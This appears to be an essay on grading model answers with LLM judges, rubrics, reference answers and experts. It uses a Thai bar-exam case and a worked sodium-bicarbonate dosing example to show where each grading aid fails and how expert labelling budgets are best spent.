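Good criteria don't make every judge competent. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), weak judges couldn't tell expert writing from a model's even with rubrics designed to bring out the difference, presumably because applying them still takes taste. The wording of a criterion matters too. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that judges' verdicts could be predicted better than chance from the rubric text alone. That may only be because some criteria are hard to meet, but vague criteria could also lead judges to give the same verdict whatever the answer contains.

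A judge can know the decisive fact and still give it too little weight. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) describes a Thai bar exam answer that reached the right conclusion without citing Section 1023/1, the provision that decided the case. One examiner gave the answer minimal credit. Claude Opus 4.6 noted the omission and called the provision decisive, but still placed the answer in a tier for correct conclusions with acceptable reasoning. The second examiner was also lenient. A reference answer would not have settled the disagreement, because the graders already knew the law. An examining board would have to decide how much the citation is worth and write that into the rubric.

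### One dosing question, four ways of grading

A question from Gunjal and colleagues' medical data shows how these aids differ. A 50-year-old man weighing 65 kg has dangerously acidic blood, with a pH of 7.05, a carbon dioxide pressure of 15 and a bicarbonate of 5. His base deficit, a measure of how much acid needs neutralising, is given as 40. The task is to work out how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. According to the reference answer, full correction would take 40 × 65 × 0.3 = 780 milliequivalents (mEq), but correcting too fast is risky, so he should get about 150 mEq.

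Here are three invented answers. Answer A works through the formula with all the patient's figures and recommends the full 780 mEq. Answer B recommends about 150 mEq and warns against correcting everything at once, but shows no calculation. Answer C gives no dose. It says the base deficit doesn't fit the other figures, and asks for a repeat test and the cause of the acidosis.

| Answer | Judge alone | Judge with the reference | Score from the rubric | Physician |
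|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 780 mEq, full working | May well prefer it | Rejects it | 0.48 | Rejects it as dangerous |
| B: about 150 mEq, no working | May find it thin | Accepts it | 0.43 | Might accept it, depending on the cause |
| C: no dose yet | May find it evasive | Rejects it | 0 | Probably prefers it |

Without the reference, a judge may catch arithmetic errors, but A's arithmetic is right, and a calculator would only confirm that. The reference shows that A's dose is five times too high.

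The rubric for this question gives 5 points each for the formula and the safe dose, 4 for explaining why correction should be partial, 3 each for the working and for using the patient's data, and 2 for interpreting the base deficit. It takes off 1 for recommending the full amount without mentioning the risk. If the judge gives A credit for its working, A gets 5 + 3 + 3 − 1 = 10 out of a total weight of 21, and B gets 5 + 4 = 9. The rubric covers both the dangerous dose and B's missing calculation, but under its weights good working can outweigh the danger. With the category weights that Gunjal and colleagues used in training, B leads by only 0.49 to 0.45. A physician designing the rubric could instead give zero to any answer without the safe dose.

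Only the physician is likely to question the question. A standard formula estimates the base deficit from the bicarbonate and the pH:

0.93 × (24.4 − 5 + 14.8 × (7.4 − 7.05)) ≈ 23.

The stated 40 is therefore almost certainly a mistake, and full correction would take about 450 mEq rather than 780. If the patient has diabetic ketoacidosis, guidelines also generally advise against bicarbonate at this pH. The reference answer and the rubric both repeat the question's error, so a policy trained on them would learn to avoid the answer a careful physician might prefer.

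### Where to spend the experts' time

Lee and colleagues presented much of the evidence for replacing human labels, but they still named trained experts as the gold standard in medicine and law. Few developers could pay experts to grade every answer, so it matters which part of the work the experts do.

Experts' work covers more answers when they write or check a reference than when they choose between two answers. Gunjal and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each question, which makes 120 possible pairs. At the $3 a pair that Szymanski and colleagues paid, expert verdicts on every pair would cost $360 per question. One good reference or rubric can be used to grade all 16 answers, and any the policy later writes to that question.

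If experts do label pairs, choosing the pairs well can matter more than the number. Suppose a judge labels 10,000 pairs, of which 1,000 belong to a specialist field where it is wrong 90% of the time, and the developer can afford 1,000 expert labels for $3,000. If the experts label pairs at random, about 100 of their labels fall in that field, which reduces the share of wrong labels there from 90% to 81%, and the policy still learns the wrong preference. Spending the whole budget on the specialist field would replace every wrong label there. For the policy to start learning in the right direction, most labels in the field must be right, which requires experts to relabel more than 44% of its pairs.

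Huang, Qu and colleagues used the judge's confidence to decide which pairs to pass on, but confidence is risky to rely on in a field the judge doesn't know. Krumdick and colleagues' results suggest it would be better for experts to write a few questions on each subject, see which ones the judge answers correctly, and take over the judging in subjects where it fails. This wouldn't catch a judge that knows the facts but weighs them badly, as in the Thai exam, so the experts should also grade some pairs from the subjects where it passes.

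Experts are also needed to measure the finished policy, and here a weak judge saves them surprisingly little work. A developer can have the judge grade a very large number of answers, have experts grade a sample, and use the sample to correct the judge's average. If ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the experts', the number of expert labels needed for a given precision falls to a share

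1 − ρ²

of what it would be without the judge. Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time and the judge's verdicts are also right 90% of the time, with all its mistakes being rejections of good answers. Then ρ² is 0.44, and 56 expert labels do the work of 100. If half the mistakes are acceptances of bad answers, ρ² is only 0.20, and it takes 80. When the judge is no more accurate than the policy, no correction of this kind can save more than half of the expert labels.
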